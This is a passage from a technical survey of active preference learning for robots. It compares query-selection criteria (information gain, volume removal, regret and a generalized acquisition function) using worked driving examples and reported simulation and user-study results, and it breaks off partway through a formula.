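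The question with the largest information gain can still be hard to answer. The score averages the person's uncertainty over the posterior, so a passenger whose weights lie near the cut may struggle with a question that most other passengers would find easy. Once the posterior is narrow, any question that splits it evenly offers two options that the passenger values almost equally. If only two candidates remain, half a degree on either side of the cut, even ψ = (4, −9.6) provides just 0.0015 bits, because both passengers would answer almost at random.

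### The withdrawn guarantee

In 2019 Bıyık and colleagues proved that information gain has the same guarantee as volume removal, but for the information gained rather than the volume removed. The proof assumes a finite set of questions, ignores sampling errors and relies on a 1978 theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher about submodular functions.

That theorem concerns sets of questions chosen in advance. If a person's answers are independent once w is known, another question adds less information the more questions the set already contains, on average over the possible answers. The theorem would therefore cover a batch that the robot builds by repeatedly adding the question that contributes the most joint information. But a robot that adapts its questions chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers, and a particular answer can make the next question more valuable.

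Suppose the car is 90 per cent sure that its passenger has weights w₁ rather than w₂. A clear question, which the passenger would answer without error and in opposite ways under w₁ and w₂, is worth 0.47 bits. The car first asks a less clear question, which the passenger would answer correctly 90 per cent of the time under either set of weights. There is an 18 per cent chance that the answer will favour w₂, which would make the two sets equally probable and raise the value of the clear question to 1 bit. An answer favouring w₁ would lower the value to 0.10 bits. The average is 0.26 bits, lower than before, as submodularity requires. But the possible rise to 1 bit violates adaptive submodularity, the property behind the guarantee for volume removal, which requires that the value not rise after any answer.

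In the journal version, Bıyık and colleagues withdrew the guarantee because information gain is "only submodular, but not adaptive submodular".

A greedy policy can do very badly. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives a family of examples, including one in which the learner must identify one of 1,024 classes. Each class has a ten-digit binary number, and a hidden switch is either on or off. One test reveals the switch. Ten tests each report whether a particular digit of the number matches the switch. Each class also has its own test, which reports whether that class is the right one.

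A learner that tests the switch and then the ten digits will find the class in 11 tests. But a greedy learner that scores tests by their information about the class gives the switch test a score of zero, because the switch alone provides no information about the class. It gives the digit tests a score of zero too, because a match is uninformative while the switch is unknown. It therefore checks the classes one at a time, which takes about 500 tests on average.

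This example doesn't fit the usual logistic model of a person comparing trajectories, which treats the person's mistakes as independent once w is known. Here, the hidden switch affects many results at once. The greedy learner also isn't rewarded for learning about the switch. If it counted information about the class and the switch together, each of the 11 useful tests would provide one bit, and it would finish in 11 tests.

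A robot could face a similar problem if an unknown trait of the person affected every answer, such as δ, the smallest difference the person can perceive. Bıyık and colleagues considered scoring questions by their information about w alone, averaged over the possible values of δ, but this requires a new set of weight samples for each value. To save time, they scored questions by their information about w and δ together. They expected this to reduce performance somewhat, since only w matters in the end, but it does raise the scores of questions that teach the robot about δ.

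*Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) partly answers when greedy choice works. It proves that greedily maximizing information gain is near-optimal for some problems even with persistent noise, which repeating a test does not average away. The proof requires the noise to meet a separability condition, and the paper gives examples in which the greedy policy fails to select informative tests because separability is too low.

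Greedy information gain did well in Golovin and colleagues' experiments, although they also gave an example in which it does badly. They simulated 1,000 people choosing between pairs of lotteries, with logistic noise, and tried to identify which of four economic theories each person followed. Information gain was significantly more accurate than random questions. Uncertainty sampling, which considers only how unpredictable the answer is, did significantly worse than random. So did a rule that maximises the probability mass eliminated, much as volume removal does. These results, from a task unrelated to robots, support subtracting the person's uncertainty. Golovin and colleagues' new criterion did better than information gain in this test, but the two were about equal when the theories' parameters were uncertain.

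### When to stop asking

Each question takes up some of the person's time, so Bıyık and colleagues also worked out when a robot should stop. They give each question Q a cost c(Q), measured in bits, and look for the question with the largest value of

information gain − c(Q).

If this value is negative even for the best question, the robot stops.

The proof applies to any longer series of questions that the robot might ask instead of stopping. The total information from the series is the sum of what each question adds to the answers before it. By submodularity, no question adds more information later than it would now, and each question's cost already exceeds the information it would provide now. The total cost of the series therefore exceeds the total information. Conversely, if the best question provides information worth at least its cost, asking it does not reduce the expected value of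 information minus cost.

Like the withdrawn guarantee, this argument works only for a series of questions fixed in advance. Suppose the car is 90 per cent sure of w₁, and passengers answer even its best questions correctly only 90 per cent of the time. Such a question is worth 0.21 bits. If each question costs 0.23 bits, the car stops under the rule. But it could ask one question and continue only if the answer points to w₂. A second question would then be worth 0.53 bits, a net gain of 0.30. The first question loses 0.02 bits on average, and the 18 per cent chance of a worthwhile second question adds 0.05, so the plan has a small net gain. The rule can therefore stop too early, though the loss in this case is small. The journal version, which withdrew the guarantee, still includes the stopping theorem and its proof.

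Bıyık and colleagues tested the stopping rule in simulation with two kinds of cost, one that was the same for every question and one that was lower when the trajectories differed mainly in one feature. Both include a constant, ε, which determines how soon the robot stops. To set ε, they simulated 100 users and recorded the value that would have stopped the questions once alignment had levelled off. They then used the average of these values for another 100 users. In all four tasks, the robot stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

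This test measured success by the quantity that the rule is designed to maximise. The users were simulated, so their true weights were known and could be used to tune ε. With a real user, somebody would have to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of that person's time.

### Simulations with 100 sets of weights

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in the same four simulated tasks they used to test "About Equal": driving, tossing, the robot arm and the linear dynamical system. They drew 100 true weight vectors at random from the unit sphere and generated answers from the choice model. Both methods picked from the same pool of 500,000 pairs.

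Choosing queries by information gain aligned the learned weights with the true ones significantly faster in every task, whether or not users had the "About Equal" option.

Searching a fixed pool exhaustively might have put volume removal at a disadvantage, because a local search is less likely to select nearly identical pairs. Bıyık and colleagues therefore repeated three of the tasks with a continuous search over the controls, and information gain was again faster. They left out the robot arm because its trajectories took too long to optimise.

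Simulated users sometimes gave wrong answers, choosing against their own weights. They gave far fewer wrong answers to information-gain questions than to volume-removal questions, but only slightly fewer than to random ones. Most of the difficulty therefore came from volume removal's tendency to select questions whose options were nearly equal to the user. Information gain's advantage was largest in the early questions, when the posterior is still wide enough for a question to be both unpredictable to the robot and clear to the person.

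The simulated users made mistakes exactly as the logistic model predicts, and information gain is calculated with the same model, which determines which questions count as easy. The simulations therefore show how well information gain works when the model is right about people. Only tests with real people could show whether they find the same questions easy.

### Studies with 15 and 12 people

Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 worked with a real Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm. The researchers described the features in plain language and, to encourage consistent answers, had participants rank them first. In each task, participants then answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by each method. The questions came in random order, and participants did not know which method had chosen each one. They had to pick one of two trajectories each time.

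| Measure | Driving | Tossing | Fetch robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was easy to choose" (rated 1 to 7) | Higher with information gain (p < 0.005) | Higher with information gain (p < 0.005) | Higher with information gain (p < 0.005) |
| Questions whose options looked the same | Fewer with information gain (p < 0.05) | Fewer with information gain (p < 0.005) | No significant difference |
| Preferred final trajectory | Information gain (p < 0.05) | Information gain (p < 0.05) | Not tested |

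For the final comparison, participants watched two trajectories, one optimised for the weights learned by each method, and rated which came closer to their preferences. The most important result for users is that 15 information-gain questions led to better behaviour as well as being more pleasant to answer. The comparison did not include the Fetch robot because optimising its trajectories would have taken too long.

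The studies did not include random questions. In the simulations, random questions were almost as easy as those chosen by information gain, so the ease ratings may reflect the faults of volume removal more than a special strength of information gain. The robot learned less from random questions in many earlier simulations, but these studies can't show how large that difference would be with real people.

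The journal version cites later research by Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey suggesting that information-gain questions, though easy to answer, can mislead people about what the robot has learned. This may be because the robot chooses trajectories for the contrast between them, so neither needs to reflect the robot's current estimate of what the person wants.

### Options that are too different

Under the logistic model, a choice keeps getting easier as the difference in reward grows. In the table of four passengers, the best question offered four more units of speed for 9.6 fewer units of clearance, and a larger ψ in the same direction would have scored higher. But people may find it hard to compare a timid trajectory with a reckless one if both are far from anything they want.

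In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) raise this objection, arguing that people answer most confidently when the options are neither nearly identical nor so different that they lose "a common ground of comparison". They present this as typical human behaviour but do not measure it.

Their method uses an ideal-point model, in which each person has a favourite point in the same space as the options and prefers the option closer to it. With a weighted sum, by contrast, if more clearance is good, even more is always better. The cut in the ideal-point model runs halfway between the two options and can lie anywhere, whereas every cut for a linear reward passes through the origin.

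Let d_A and d_B be the squared distances from the person's ideal point to the two options. Nadagouda and colleagues assume that people judge these distances with errors that grow in proportion to the distances themselves. The probability of choosing A is then the logistic function of

(d_B − d_A) / (σ₀ √(d_A² + d_B²)),

where σ₀ sets the amount of noise. Suppose a passenger's ideal speed is one unit above the midpoint of the two speeds on offer, and σ₀ = 0.3. If the options lie 0.1 units on either side of the midpoint, the passenger picks the closer one 71 per cent of the time. This rises to 97 per cent when the options lie 1 unit from the midpoint, then falls back to 71 per cent when they lie 10 units from it.

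The Info-Synth algorithm constructs a question directly from the posterior instead of searching a pool. It approximates the posterior with a normal distribution and places the midpoint of the two options at the mean, which makes both answers equally likely and so maximises the robot's uncertainty. To minimise the person's uncertainty, it then separates the options along the direction in which the posterior is widest, because the possible ideal points tend to lie farther from the cut in that direction. A one-dimensional search finds the best distance between the options. Because the algorithm chooses the midpoint before the direction and distance, the derivation does not prove that the question has the largest possible information gain.

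Toubia and colleagues reached almost the same rule in 2004 by requiring choice balance and postchoice symmetry. They needed a separate rule to cut across the longest axis, but when the person's mistakes depend on how close the options are, maximizing information gain already favours that cut.

Nadagouda and colleagues tested the approach in three settings:

- **Synthetic preferences.** In four dimensions, Info-Synth located simulated users more accurately than random questions did. It matched an earlier synthesis method when there was little noise and beat it when there was more, although that method was not designed for this response model. It also did better than picking the most informative pair from a set of 500 points.
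- **Text summaries.** Here the algorithm had to choose from existing pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, so it first shortlisted pairs similar to the ideal question. It predicted preferences about as well as a search through every pair and took much less time. The test used the data of a single user, chosen at random.
- **Controller tuning.** The algorithm tuned the controller of a simulated wheeled robot that had to follow a path. It achieved the lowest tracking error in every experiment, though picking from a pool sometimes did equally well.

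None of these tests shows that people find very different trajectories hard to compare, or that the method would help learn linear reward weights. A robot can set its controller to any values the algorithm requests, but it can't always produce a trajectory with the features the algorithm wants. The objection is also to the logistic model and not to information gain, which Nadagouda and colleagues still use. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their approach is only as good as its model of the person.

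### Neural-network rewards

Information gain doesn't require a linear reward. The sampled formula needs only a set of plausible reward functions and the probability of each answer under each function. Samples are hard to obtain when the reward is a neural network, because a network has thousands of parameters or more. Researchers often train several networks separately and treat them as samples, which is slow.

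*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) instead keeps a normal distribution over 200 numbers that determine all the parameters of a small network. After each answer, the program updates this distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for revising an estimate from noisy measurements. The filter uses only the latest answer, so the program doesn't have to retrain on earlier ones. The program then draws 100 networks from the distribution and uses them in the same formula as for linear weights.

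The method was compared with four alternatives on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions per task and computer-generated answers. Averaged over the tasks, it predicted preferences at least as well as any of the others and ran about five times as fast as training five separate networks. Questions were also chosen by entropy and by how much the sampled networks disagreed, but information gain was the only criterion that did at least as well as random selection for all five methods.

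The normal distribution has a single peak, so the method suits one person's preferences better than a mixture of several people's. When the labels came from a crowd of human annotators, none of the five methods predicted preferences well. Zhou and Biyik also say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models as large as today's foundation models.

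## Regret: choosing queries by the behaviour at stake, from 2020

Information about the weights helps a robot only if it changes what the robot does. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, pointed out that many weight vectors often share the same best trajectory. A question that distinguishes between such vectors may have a high information gain, but the answer won't improve the robot's behaviour. They proposed choosing questions by regret, which measures how much worse off a person would be if the robot planned with the wrong weights.

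They illustrated the problem with 3,000 random weight vectors for the driving simulator, comparing each with a user's true weights in two ways. Weight error rescales the alignment so that 0 means the same direction and 1 the opposite direction:

weight error = (1 − alignment) / 2.

Path error ignores the weights and judges the trajectory P that the robot plans with them:

path error = c(P, w_true) / c*(w_true) − 1.

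Here the cost c(P, w) is a weighted sum of features, with lower values being better, and c*(w) is the lowest cost any trajectory can achieve. A path error of 0.2 means that the person's cost is 20 per cent higher than necessary. The weight errors spread evenly over their range, but the path errors clustered around a few values, even though the car's controls vary continuously.

The same researchers had already tried to use this structure in 2019. They divided the weights into equivalence regions, grouping together all weights with the same best trajectory, and asked questions that would reject as many regions as possible. But in some problems any single answer affects only a few regions, so the method learns slowly. Regret also measures how much worse one region's best trajectory is if the true weights lie in another region.

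### The regret ratio

Let P be the best trajectory for weights w^P. Its regret under some other weights w^Q is

r(w^P, w^Q) = c(P, w^Q) / c*(w^Q).

A ratio of 1 means that a person with weights w^Q loses nothing if the robot follows P, and a ratio of 2 means that they bear twice the necessary cost. The mistake could also go the other way, so Wilde and colleagues add the two ratios to get the symmetric regret. They then multiply by the posterior probabilities of both vectors, which stops the robot from asking about weights that earlier answers have made implausible:

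score = p(w^P) × p(w^Q) × [r(w^P, w^Q) + r(w^Q, w^P)].

Maximising this score over a continuous range of weights is a non-convex problem, so the algorithm works with a finite sample:

1. Sample a set of weight vectors and plan the best trajectory for each.
2. Find the pair of vectors with the highest score and show the person their two trajectories.
3. Multiply the probability of each vector that agrees with the answer by 0.85 and that of every other vector by 0.15, then rescale.
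4. After the last answer, average the vectors, weighted by their probabilities, and plan the final trajectory with the average.

The third step assumes a fixed error rate, as entropy pursuit does. The regret ratios don't depend on the answers, so the program can compute them once and only has to update the probabilities after each question.

### An example with three manoeuvres

Suppose the car is stuck behind a slow lorry and has three options. Each option's penalty is the seconds lost plus v times the closeness to the lorry, where v is how many seconds the passenger would give up to avoid one unit of closeness. Four values of v are equally likely.

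| Manoeuvre | Seconds lost | Closeness | Cost if v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 110 |
| Pass slightly wider | 15 | 8 | 23 | 31 | 39 | 95 |
| Stay behind | 55 | 0 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

Passing close is best for the first two passengers, passing slightly wider is best for the third, and staying behind is best for the fourth. The next table gives the scores for the three possible questions, assuming error-free answers.

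| Question | How it divides the passengers | Information gain (bits) | Largest symmetric regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close or slightly wider? | 2 and 2 | 1.00 | 2.18 |
| Close or stay behind? | 3 and 1 | 0.81 | 4.75 |
| Slightly wider or stay behind? | 3 and 1 | 0.81 | 3.14 |

Information gain selects the first question because it splits the passengers evenly, while regret selects the second. If the car passes close when v = 10, the passenger's cost is 110 instead of 55, a ratio of 2. If it stays behind when v = 1, the cost is 55 instead of 20, a ratio of 2.75. The ratios sum to 4.75.

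After one answer, the car plans with the average of the remaining values of v. If it asked the first question, its path error averages 0.10 over the four passengers, because it can't tell v = 3 from v = 10 and stays behind for both. If it asked the second question, its path error averages 0.006. The car might then pass close when v = 3, but that passenger barely minds.

Under the logistic choice model, the two criteria can agree. If the costs enter the formula in the units shown, passengers with v = 2 or v = 3 often answer the first question wrongly. Its information gain falls to 0.51 bits, and it no longer has the higher information gain. If people were five times as sensitive to cost, the first question would provide 0.97 bits and the criteria would conflict again. Choosing by information gain therefore avoids low-stakes questions only when people also find them hard to answer.

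Regret has its own weakness, which is that the score compares two weight vectors without counting how many others lie on each side of the cut. If only one of 200 equally probable vectors favoured staying behind, the car might still ask about it first, although the answer would provide only about 0.05 bits of information. Regret therefore suits a designer who wants to limit the worst possible mistake better than one who wants a low average error.

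### Results in three simulated tasks

Wilde and colleagues compared regret with information gain in three tasks, using 200 runs of 10 questions each. Driver was the usual driving task with four features. Extended Driver added features such as distance travelled, sideways movement and acceleration. In Mobile, a robot had to cross a space containing 18 areas that a user might want it to use or avoid. Travel time was another feature, so there were 19 weights to learn.

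| Task | Weight error | Path error | Probability of a correct answer (regret / information gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Lower with information gain | Similar overall | 0.94 / 0.84 |
| Extended Driver | Little progress with either | Lower with regret in later questions | 0.96 / 0.92 |
| Mobile | Equally poor | Much lower with regret | 0.99 / 0.99 |

In Driver, regret had the lower path error between the second and eighth questions, and information gain had a slightly lower error in the last two. Regret therefore produced driving about as good as information gain did, even though it learned less accurate weights.

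The gap between regret and information gain was wider with more features. In Extended Driver, information gain did better at first but improved little after the sixth question, ending with a median path error of about 0.05. With regret, three quarters of the runs had an error very close to zero by the eighth question. In Mobile, nearly all runs using regret reached the best route after five questions. Information gain brought the median path error to zero by the eighth question, but the mean was still about 0.15 because some runs had large errors.

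Regret doesn't include the person's uncertainty in its score, but it favours pairs with large cost differences, which the simulated users, who followed the logistic model, answered more reliably. A later version of the method shows this most clearly by measuring regret as a difference in reward instead of a ratio of costs. With ψ = Φ(P) − Φ(Q), the symmetric regret becomes

ψ·w^P − ψ·w^Q,

which is largest when two plausible people would disagree most strongly about the pair.

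In the driving tasks, the two methods chose queries from different pools. Information gain used 500,000 pairs of random trajectories, while regret used 200 trajectories, each optimal for some weights, which gave 40,000 ordered pairs. A random pair may show two ways of driving that nobody would want, so the pool could account for some of regret's advantage. Wilde and colleagues state in a footnote that giving information gain the optimal trajectories "did not lead to different results", but they don't report the figures. In Mobile, where random trajectories had made information gain perform very poorly, both methods used the same pool. The large difference in that task is therefore better evidence for regret as a criterion.

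### Later tests and the lack of human answers

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, compared the criteria again using a single pool for all methods. They simulated driving with 10 features and 200 trajectories, each optimal for a random set of weights. They mainly tested a slider that lets people show how strongly they prefer one trajectory, but they also tested ordinary choices with an "About Equal" option. The table gives the averages for those choices over 284 runs. Relative reward is the reward of the planned trajectory divided by that of the user's best one, so 1 is ideal.

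| Measure and method | After 5 questions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, information gain | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Alignment, regret | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Alignment, random questions | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Relative reward, information gain | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Relative reward, regret | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Relative reward, random questions | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

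Information gain learned the weights better, as in 2020, but regret's advantage in behaviour almost disappeared. Regret was slightly ahead after five questions and slightly behind after 20. With slider answers, regret led by 0.96 to 0.92 after five questions, and both methods reached 1.00 after 20. These results suggest that regret's advantage is not large in every task with many features. They don't show that the earlier advantage came from the pools, because the tasks and noise models differ from those of 2020.

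Concentrating on the best trajectory also had a drawback in the 2021 simulations. When answers had little noise, regret-based questions were worse than random ones for predicting how users would answer new, randomly chosen questions. Many of those new questions compared two mediocre trajectories, which regret-based selection is not designed to ask about. A robot that has to model or explain a person's preferences needs to predict such choices, though one that only has to act well may not.

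The 2020 paper called for a user study. In 2021, Wilde and colleagues ran two, in which 18 and 14 people taught a Fetch robot to serve a drink. They tested only information-gain and random questions, not regret questions. When people answered with a slider, they rated the final trajectory 4.2 out of 5 after information-gain questions and 3.6 after random ones (p ≈ 0.05).

*CRED*, the 2026 method that also redesigns the surroundings, offers indirect evidence that people may find it easier to compare trajectories that each make sense for some set of preferences. Like the regret method, it plans the best trajectory for each of several sampled weight vectors, but it scores the resulting pairs by information gain. In Tung and colleagues' study, 25 people rated how easy it was to choose. The median rating was 6 out of 7 for CRED, compared with 4.5 for random trajectories in random surroundings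 and 5 for trajectories based on the average weights. But the study doesn't separate the effect of the trajectories from that of the redesigned surroundings, and it didn't test regret as a score.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

Path error describes behaviour in one situation, but a robot usually has to act in many. In 2020, Wilde and colleagues tested whether an error measured in one driving scene predicted path error in five others, where the second car started from a different place. They generated 200 estimates for each of 40 simulated users. Path error in the first scene had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the new scenes, compared with 0.28 for weight error. In Extended Driver, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

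In Mobile, neither error predicted anything. Each feature there describes a particular area, so learning to cross one part of the space gives no information about areas the robot did not have to consider. Choosing queries by regret could make this problem worse, because it won't select questions about an area that doesn't affect the current route. The weight for that area may stay unknown until the robot is given a different destination.

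Later work also weakened the result for driving. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) described a robot choosing between curved paths. They compared two estimates of the weights, both with an alignment of 0.98 with the true weights. In one scene, the first estimate led to a path about 1 per cent worse than the best, and the second to a path 9 per cent worse. When the goal moved, the second estimate led to the best path, and the first to a path 5 per cent worse.

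Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved that the loss in reward can be arbitrarily large unless alignment is exactly 1. They also proved that a high relative reward in one scene doesn't guarantee any minimum above zero in another. In experiments with random scenes and weights, the average correlation between relative reward in training and in test scenes was 0.48 for driving, far below the 0.92 reported in 2020. It was 0.44 for the curved paths and 0.80 for a drink-serving robot. Alignment was no better a predictor, and its average correlation with relative reward in the same scene was 0.41 to 0.45. They recommend testing in several scenes, which is common practice elsewhere in machine learning.

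Alignment and regret can also give different results when people do the teaching. Mirenzi and Admoni had 101 people teach a simulated robot by constructing comparisons themselves, taking turns with a simulated co-teacher. Between turns, the robot showed them a pair of trajectories to indicate what it had learned. Choosing this pair to correct the person's mistaken idea of what the robot knew led to better final alignment than choosing it to summarise the robot's average belief. But it did not significantly increase how much regret participants removed in their own turns.

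### Choosing what counts as equivalent

The regret method has to plan a trajectory for every sampled weight vector, and repeat this in each new situation. In Mobile, a standard planner could find the best route quickly. In the driving tasks, the optimiser sometimes returned a poor trajectory, so Wilde and colleagues checked its results against a table of trajectories computed in advance. Any remaining planning errors would make the regret values wrong.

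Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, raised this objection to regret but agreed with its proponents' criticism of information gain. They let the designer choose a function f(w, w′) that measures how well two reward functions agree for the purpose at hand. Ideally, the robot would ask the question that most improves the agreement between its learned reward and the true one. Since it doesn't know the true reward, it draws two weight vectors independently from the posterior and treats one as the truth. It asks the question after which it expects two such draws to agree most.

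Sampling a new posterior for every possible answer to every question would be slow. Bayes' rule avoids this by expressing the score in terms of the current posterior:

score = Σ_answers E[P(answer | w) × P(answer | w′) × f(w, w′)] / E[P(answer | w)].

The product in the numerator gives weight to pairs of vectors that would both have produced the answer. One set of samples is enough to score all the questions.

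The four passengers behind the lorry show how much the choice of f matters. One possible f is 1 if two passengers rank the three manoeuvres in the same order and 0 otherwise. Another is based on a loss, the sum of the two path errors when the car uses each passenger's best manoeuvre for the other. The goal is a high value for the first f and a low loss for the second.

| Question | Chance that two draws give the same ranking | Average loss between two draws |
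|---|---|---|
| Close or slightly wider? | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Close or stay behind? | 0.67 | 0.04 |

A designer who cares about the full ranking would ask the first question, which the information gain criterion also selects. The regret criterion selects the second, which a designer would ask if they cared about how serious the mistakes are.

Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f, none of which requires planning a trajectory for each weight vector:

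- **Log-likelihood** counts two rewards as similar if each gives a high probability to the choices that the other would make.
- **EPIC distance** measures how far apart two reward functions are, while ignoring certain differences that can't change the best policy.
- **ρ-projection** converts each reward into choice probabilities over a fixed set of trajectories and compares the two lists.

The designer can supply trajectories from the setting where the robot will work, even if people answer questions about a different one. This addresses part of the transfer problem, as long as the designer knows roughly what the new setting will be like.

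In all three experiments, simulated users answered questions in one setting, and the reward learned from their answers was meant for use in another. Their answers agreed with their true rewards about 95 per cent of the time.

The first experiment used artificial trajectories with 15 features, 10 of which had a different distribution in the new setting. Log-likelihood and ρ-projection both beat information gain, and each did best on its own measure. In the second, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the learned reward was then tested on a different model of arm. All three versions beat information gain on all three measures. The third used comments from a Reddit forum about veterinary questions to learn a reward for writing quality, then applied it to a philosophy forum. Log-likelihood and ρ-projection again beat information gain, but log-likelihood did better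 than ρ-projection even on the measure ρ-projection was meant to maximise. Ellis and colleagues suggest that this may be because the method looks only one question ahead.

In these comparisons, the new methods had the advantage of examples from the target setting, which information gain lacked. The results therefore show the value of using such examples, but not how much the methods would help when training and use take place in the same setting. The experiments also left out regret.

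Information gain is the special case of this framework in which the logarithm of the updated posterior probability of w replaces f. The guarantee for greedy choice, which information gain lacks, can apply to the framework only if the expected agreement is adaptive submodular and is never expected to fall as answers come in. Ellis and colleagues don't show that any of their three versions meets these conditions.

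### Information about a decision

Another way to focus on behaviour is to keep information gain but apply it to the decision instead of the weights. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) does this for the choice between two kinds of drug for Parkinson's disease. Clinicians compare descriptions of patients' outcomes, such as less tremor but worse sleep, and the algorithm learns which outcomes they prefer. Its preference model is a flexible function rather than a weighted sum.

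For each type of patient, the algorithm estimates Ψ, the probability that clinicians would prefer the outcome under the first drug to that under the second. The best policy gives the first drug whenever Ψ exceeds one half. A wrong decision has a regret of |2Ψ − 1|, which is 0.02 when Ψ = 0.51 and 0.8 when Ψ = 0.9. The algorithm chooses the next question to maximise the expected information about Ψ, averaged over the patients whom the policy will affect. Clinicians' answers about a trade-off that is equally common under both drugs may reveal much about their preferences but little about which drug to give.

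Giordani and colleagues tested the method on partly synthetic data from a group of Parkinson's patients, with 13 outcomes. With the same number of questions, it led to lower policy regret than existing criteria. The method chooses questions for their information about Ψ, not for their effect on regret, so it can still use questions on patients for whom the two drugs are almost equally good.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws a similar distinction for robots that learn from demonstrations. It uses one criterion to learn the reward and another to produce a good policy. In small grid worlds, each did at least as well as earlier methods at its own goal. One of the paper's criteria, which measures information about immediate regret, has a bound on the regret of the resulting policy. Wilde and colleagues had no such bound for their comparison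 questions in 2020.

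## Which weights the chosen queries determine, and which they leave open

Choosing queries by regret leaves some weights unlearned by design, because they don't affect the robot's behaviour. Other weights stay unknown because none of the robot's questions can reveal them. Every estimate still includes a number for each weight, so a reader can't tell from the numbers alone which weights the person's answers determined.

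### Directions that no answer reaches

Under the logistic choice model, the probability of an answer depends on the weights only through w·ψ. If a vector v is at right angles to the ψ of every question the robot has asked (v·ψ = 0), adding any multiple of v to w leaves every w·ψ unchanged. The weights w and w + v then give each answer the same probability, so the odds between them stay the same as in the prior, however many of these questions the person answers. The answers provide information only about directions in the span of the ψ vectors, which is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding them.

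Within the span, the information matrix measures how well the answers determine each direction:

information matrix = Σ p(1 − p) ψψᵀ.

The sum runs over the questions, p is the probability of choosing A, and ψψᵀ is the matrix with ψᵢψⱼ in row i and column j. The factor p(1 − p) is the curvature of the logistic log-likelihood, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as w·ψ moves away from its best value.

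Along a direction v of length 1, the information is

Σ p(1 − p)(v·ψ)².

The first factor is largest, at 0.25, when the person is indifferent, and falls to about 0.05 when they pick A 95 per cent of the time. The second grows with the square of the feature difference. Nearly identical trajectories therefore have a first factor close to 0.25 but a second close to zero. The best pairs for refining an existing estimate have very different features but are about equally valuable to this person.

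The eigenvectors of the matrix are combinations of weights at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue is the information about its combination. A large eigenvalue means that the answers determine the combination well, and an eigenvalue of zero means that they say nothing about it. If the prior is a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, the posterior variance along an eigenvector is approximately

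1 / (1/prior variance + eigenvalue).

### Two features that always change together

Suppose the passenger cares about clearance, smoothness and speed, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. On this road, a car that keeps more clearance also brakes less, so each extra unit of clearance comes with exactly one extra unit of smoothness. Every question then has the form ψ = (a, a, b), and

w·ψ = a(w₁ + w₂) + b w₃.

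The answers can reveal w₁ + w₂ and w₃, but never w₁ − w₂.

Suppose the true weights satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 0.8 and w₃ = 0.6, and the car asks about (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, −1) and (0, 0, 1) ten times each. Each weight has an independent normal prior with a standard deviation of 1.

| Combination of weights | Information from 30 answers | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|
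| 0.62w₁ + 0.62w₂ − 0.48w₃ | 11.1 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 0.34w₁ + 0.34w₂ + 0.88w₃ | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 0.71w₁ − 0.71w₂ | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The standard deviation of w₁ by itself falls from 1 to 0.75. This is most of the possible reduction, because the standard deviation can't fall below 0.71 no matter how many answers come in.

The car still reports separate values for w₁ and w₂, but the prior determines how their total is split. With the symmetric prior, the estimates approach 0.4 and 0.4. If the designer had given clearance a prior standard deviation of 2 and left smoothness at 1, the same answers from the passenger would lead to estimates approaching 0.64 and 0.16.

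Requiring ‖w‖ = 1 still leaves two weight vectors that fit the true totals: (0.8, 0, 0.6), for a passenger who doesn't care about smoothness, and (0, 0.8, 0.6), for one who doesn't care about clearance. The two passengers answer every question the same way, yet the alignment between their weights is only 0.36. If they are equally likely under the prior, the posterior mean is (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), which has an alignment of 0.82 with either.

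The ambiguity is harmless on this road because both passengers rank all the trajectories in the same order. But when the car can gain clearance by braking hard, one passenger would want it to brake and the other would not, and the posterior mean does not indicate whether it should.

Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation has a similar effect. If each question has the form (1.1, 0.9, b) or (0.9, 1.1, b), the first two features contribute only a hundredth as much information about w₁ − w₂ as about w₁ + w₂. Estimating the difference to a given precision would therefore take about a hundred times as many answers as estimating the sum to the same precision.

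### What each score leaves uncertain

Choosing questions by volume removal, information gain or regret can reduce uncertainty only within the span of the available questions, but each criterion leaves different weights uncertain within that span. Suppose the car has narrowed the possibilities to the two passengers above and can now also offer pairs that separate clearance from smoothness. The table measures regret as a difference in reward.

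| ψ (clearance, smoothness, speed) | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) | Symmetric regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 3, −4) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, −3, 0) | 0.50 | 0.59 | 4.8 |

Volume removal gives all three questions the same score, so the weights it leaves uncertain depend partly on where its search happens to stop. The second pair shows two very different trajectories, but both passengers are indifferent between them, so their answers can't distinguish the two passengers.

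Information gain picks the third question. When the posterior is narrow, the gain is approximately

0.72 × p(1 − p) × variance of w·ψ,

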